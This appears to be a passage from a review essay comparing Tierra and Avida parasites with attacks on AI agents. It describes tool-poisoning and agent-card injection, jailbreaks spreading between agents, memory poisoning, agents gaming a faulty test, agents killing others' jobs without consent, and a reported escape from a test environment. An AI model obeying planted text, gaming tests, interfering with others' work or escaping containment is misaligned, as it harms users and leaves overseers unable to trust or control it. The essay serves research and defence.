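Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search". Tierra resolves such a clash by taking the nearest matching label, and a duplicated label produced its first parasite. MCP recommends that the application tell the tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It also warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique.

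A name can be separate from a permission, whereas a template in Tierra serves as both. An MCP server that identifies its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use the thing it names, such as a particular shopping cart. If the server doesn't identify its callers, anyone who knows the name can use the thing, so the specification recommends hard-to-guess names that expire soon.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard by which one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it treats the other agent as opaque, meaning that the caller doesn't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The caller sees an "agent card", a public file that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it, and can follow the progress and results of the tasks it has sent. A caller should not be able to read someone else's task just by knowing its number.

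A2A has no standard registry of agents. A calling agent finds others at known web addresses, in catalogues or through its own settings, so its operator can limit which agents it can reach. This is a little like Tierra's search limit, although it isn't based on distance between memory addresses.

The card is a weak point because its text goes into the caller's context. Ghumare advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input. An attacker can put instructions in the card's descriptions, or copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card digitally. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the card, but the caller must still decide whether to trust the signer.

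A2A does not cover payment, so each agent's operator has to decide how much work to accept from a caller and what to charge for it. MCP requires servers to limit the rate of calls to their tools.

MCP also has a feature, called "sampling", that lets servers use their clients' computing resources. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both standards, describes it as a way for a server to request text from a model through the client. The server thus uses a model that someone else has supplied, with the client's cooperation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project deprecated sampling in July, though it will keep working for at least another year, and suggests that servers contact a model provider directly instead. The Foundation interprets the change as a narrowing of the protocol's scope, so it isn't evidence that servers had abused the feature.

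### Misleading descriptions

In a tool-poisoning attack, someone hides instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that these instructions affect the agent before any tool runs, because the model reads the descriptions while deciding what to do. The MCPTox benchmark contains 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. According to the summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), twenty widely used agent setups generally failed the benchmark, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

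A poisoned description can also affect someone else's tools. Willison describes how a malicious server can intercept calls meant for a trusted one if an agent is connected to both. The servers don't need access to each other, because both can influence the model.

*MCPXKIT* (2025) found that agents choose tools largely by their descriptions and pay little attention to what the tools do. Two kinds of attack that used misleading descriptions succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the researchers ran each attack only ten times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Tierra's programs have the same weakness, since the parasites that lost their CPUs to hyper-parasites had found exactly the label they were searching for.

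### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a jailbreak spread from agent to agent through simulated populations of up to a million AI agents that chatted in random pairs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules.

More recent experiments use agents that have jobs to do. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and told one of them to spread an idea, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI. That agent could only send direct messages, while the others could also edit files, including a memory file. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file ended up clearly promoting the idea.

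Benign ideas spread among nearly all the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents without a task or identity were more susceptible. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely.

Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them to the rest. The researchers had developed these texts in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, so part of the drop may come from using them in a different kind of team.

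Agents can pass on instructions even if they have private memories and no way to message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had a personal assistant and exchanged ordinary documents. In the larger simulations, instructions planted in one document reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-offs, even when the assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

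When the assistants copied the planted text, they summarised it, reworded it or left parts out, so it degraded with every hand-off. The main experiments therefore gave the attacker outside help to keep the copies accurate. Strict limits on the assistants' internet access would have blocked that help, and the high figures are for assistants without such limits.

How often people exchange documents also affects the spread. Depending on the workload, assistants in these simulations received an average of 1.2 to 4.6 documents from other assistants. Every document received is also a document that someone passed on, so the average number passed on is the same. If each hand-off transmits the instructions with probability *p*, one infected assistant infects about 1.2*p* to 4.6*p* others. The number of infected assistants keeps growing only if this figure is above 1:

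| Documents passed on per assistant | Chance of transmission needed at each hand-off |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 4.6 | 22% |

The real thresholds must be higher, because an assistant infected late has fewer documents left to pass on, and some documents go to assistants that are already infected. Still, text that often fails to get copied can spread in a group whose assistants exchange many documents and die out in a group that exchanges few.

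Memory helps such instructions last. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most models were vulnerable to poisoned notes, because agents rarely examined their stored notes as carefully as new input. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the others. If several users share one memory, one user can plant an entry that affects everyone. *SMSR* cites an attack on shared agents that planted its entries about 98% of the time.

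### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad behaviour can spread without anyone telling an agent to pass it on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade.

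When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied among models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

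Vaid gives two possible explanations. The record may show agents that the team tolerates cheating, or it may simply show them how to do it. There is some evidence for both:

| What the agents saw | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 4 of 68 (agents in teams) | 30 of 68 (agents working alone) |
| A working cheat, with no word on who wrote it or whether it was accepted | 4 of 60 (agents working alone) | 12 of 60 (agents working alone) |

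Rejecting cheats therefore did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled as rejected.

In another experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network where each saw the work of six neighbours. One agent always cheated, and no submission carried a label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. This could mean that local contact slows the spread, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two kinds of network differ.

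This is imitation, not parasitism, because the agent whose cheat others copy loses nothing and its imitators don't use its computing time. The cheating harms whoever relies on the tests.

### Agents with a common budget

Agents with separate contexts can still harm each other through the resources they share. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight budget for AI services that was too small for all their jobs. In some runs, one agent served everyone. In others, each researcher had an agent, and these agents could kill or shrink one another's jobs. The score was the value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible result:

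| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Of the behaviors in these experiments, this interference is the closest to resource theft, because stopping one job leaves more of the budget for other jobs.

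But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping an unimportant job can free money for an important one, so the group may gain even though one person loses. In the energy soup, by contrast, the STEAL instruction destroys part of what it takes.

In larger teams, low scores were associated with inaction and with spending on jobs that never finished. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, both when only the lead had tools for changing jobs and when it just gave advice, so the improvement didn't depend on taking tools away from the other agents.

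Agents sometimes did better when they couldn't message one another directly. In a simulated clinic where agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in 70% with them. The agents shared the calendar and the patients' notes, so even those that couldn't send messages could exchange information.

### Separating reading from acting

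Designers can restore something like Tierra's distinction between reading and running. *SPA* (2026) describes a system with two models, which handles a piece of outside text as follows:

1. A planning model writes a narrow question about the text.
2. A second model reads the text and answers the question. It has no tools and no access to the plan.
3. The answer must fit a format fixed in advance, such as a date or a list of names.

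If the text contains an order, the second model cannot carry it out. The model could still return a false date, so the design protects the agent's actions better than the information it relies on. The design resembles message-passing in Avida, where organisms can send each other numbers but not code.

This protection makes agents more expensive to run. *SPIDES* (2026) tested a related design for agents that browse the web and estimated that it roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

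*APPA* (2026) discusses systems that mark information from untrusted sources and stop it from influencing sensitive actions. A strict version never removes the marks, so once an agent has read an outside web page, everything it does afterwards may count as contaminated. The agent can then get stuck halfway through a task that requires sending an email. *APPA* proposes ways to recover without abandoning the task.

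A warning takes much less effort, but it works only if the model heeds it, whereas a model without tools can't misuse them, whatever it reads. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a short warning highly effective. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning from an honest teammate if the cheat in the record was unlabeled, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

### What is copied, what varies and what selects

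AI agents don't copy themselves the way digital organisms do. The models in Vaid's experiments were fixed, so an agent that cheated did not leave more agents like itself. An agent that kills another agent's job doesn't either. Such agents may exploit others, but they aren't parasites in the sense used for digital organisms.

A text that spreads between agents is closer to a parasite. Like a parasite in Avida, it needs a host's processor time to do anything. It can also harm the host. In one of the runs that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, the agents abandoned their project to work for AI supremacy. Whether a text affects an agent depends on the agent's model and existing instructions, somewhat as Avida's matching rule makes infection depend on the host's tasks.

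The main difference is where the variation and selection came from. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite candidate texts, scored them by how well they spread and kept improving the best ones. This is a genetic algorithm, which uses the kind of outside scoring that Ray wanted to avoid. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent revised the planted instructions under human supervision until they worked, and the researchers then kept them fixed.

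These experiments therefore support about the same conclusion as those in which researchers injected parasites into Avida. They show that such texts can spread once someone has made them, but not how often one would arise by itself. Agents do create variation when they reword texts, but in the document experiments this mostly damaged the texts.

| | Tierra's parasites | Instructions that spread | Cheating by example | Poisoned tool descriptions |
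|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | A genome | A text, often reworded | A way of cheating | Nothing needs to be |
| Where new versions come from | Copying errors | A search by researchers, and rewording | Each agent's own work | The attacker |
| What decides which versions last | Competition for memory | Researchers' scores, then what agents store and pass on | What teammates see and which label it carries | The attacker's choice |

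Agents pass on little of the cheating they learn by example. In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem. The cheats there had never been labelled "accepted", so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that agents cheated less once the example was gone.

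Vaid raises the possibility that cheating could last longer in systems where accepted work shapes later agents. If a company trained new models on accepted code, or kept that code as examples, a faulty test would select for cheating and later agents would inherit it. These experiments ended too soon to show whether this happens.

### Lessons that depend on evolution

A soup of mutating programs can stay free of parasites for a long time because the necessary mutations are unlikely to occur together. That improbability gives little protection against a person, who can make many changes at once, or against an AI agent that someone has told to search for an attack. The absence of attacks so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than the absence of parasites is for a soup.

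Findings about reproductive advantage don't apply to AI agents either. Tierra's parasites reproduce faster because their genomes are short, but an agent that skips part of its work doesn't produce more copies of itself. AI agents also don't normally take over their partners and inherit what they own, as programs in the energy soup do, so the limited theft there is no reason to expect agents that share a budget to show restraint.

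A shortage of hosts protects agents less than it protects programs in a soup, because an attacker can plant the same instructions again whenever new agents appear.

### Lessons about access

Attacks need a route whether they are designed or arise by chance, so access rules still matter, and they work best if they cover every route. When Cicala and colleagues disabled one group of copying instructions in their soup, programs evolved to copy themselves with another. Similarly, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that when researchers disabled the agents' memory feature, some agents passed on the goals they had been given through shared files instead. Isolation can also fail altogether. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and operated for days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing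 AI models, before anyone detected them.

Limiting contact should slow the spread of planted instructions, as the estimate for exchanged documents suggests. The experimental evidence is weaker. Ideas spread less when a single agent stood between the source and the rest of the team, but the comparison of network shapes was inconclusive. Contact also has benefits that designers don't have to weigh in a soup of competing programs. The agents that shared a research budget achieved almost nothing without messages.

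Restarting an agent clears its context but not necessarily its files, much as Tierra's reaper leaves a dead program's code in place. In the coding project, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last turn to update their memory files. An operator who restarts an infected agent but keeps its memory files may reinfect it.
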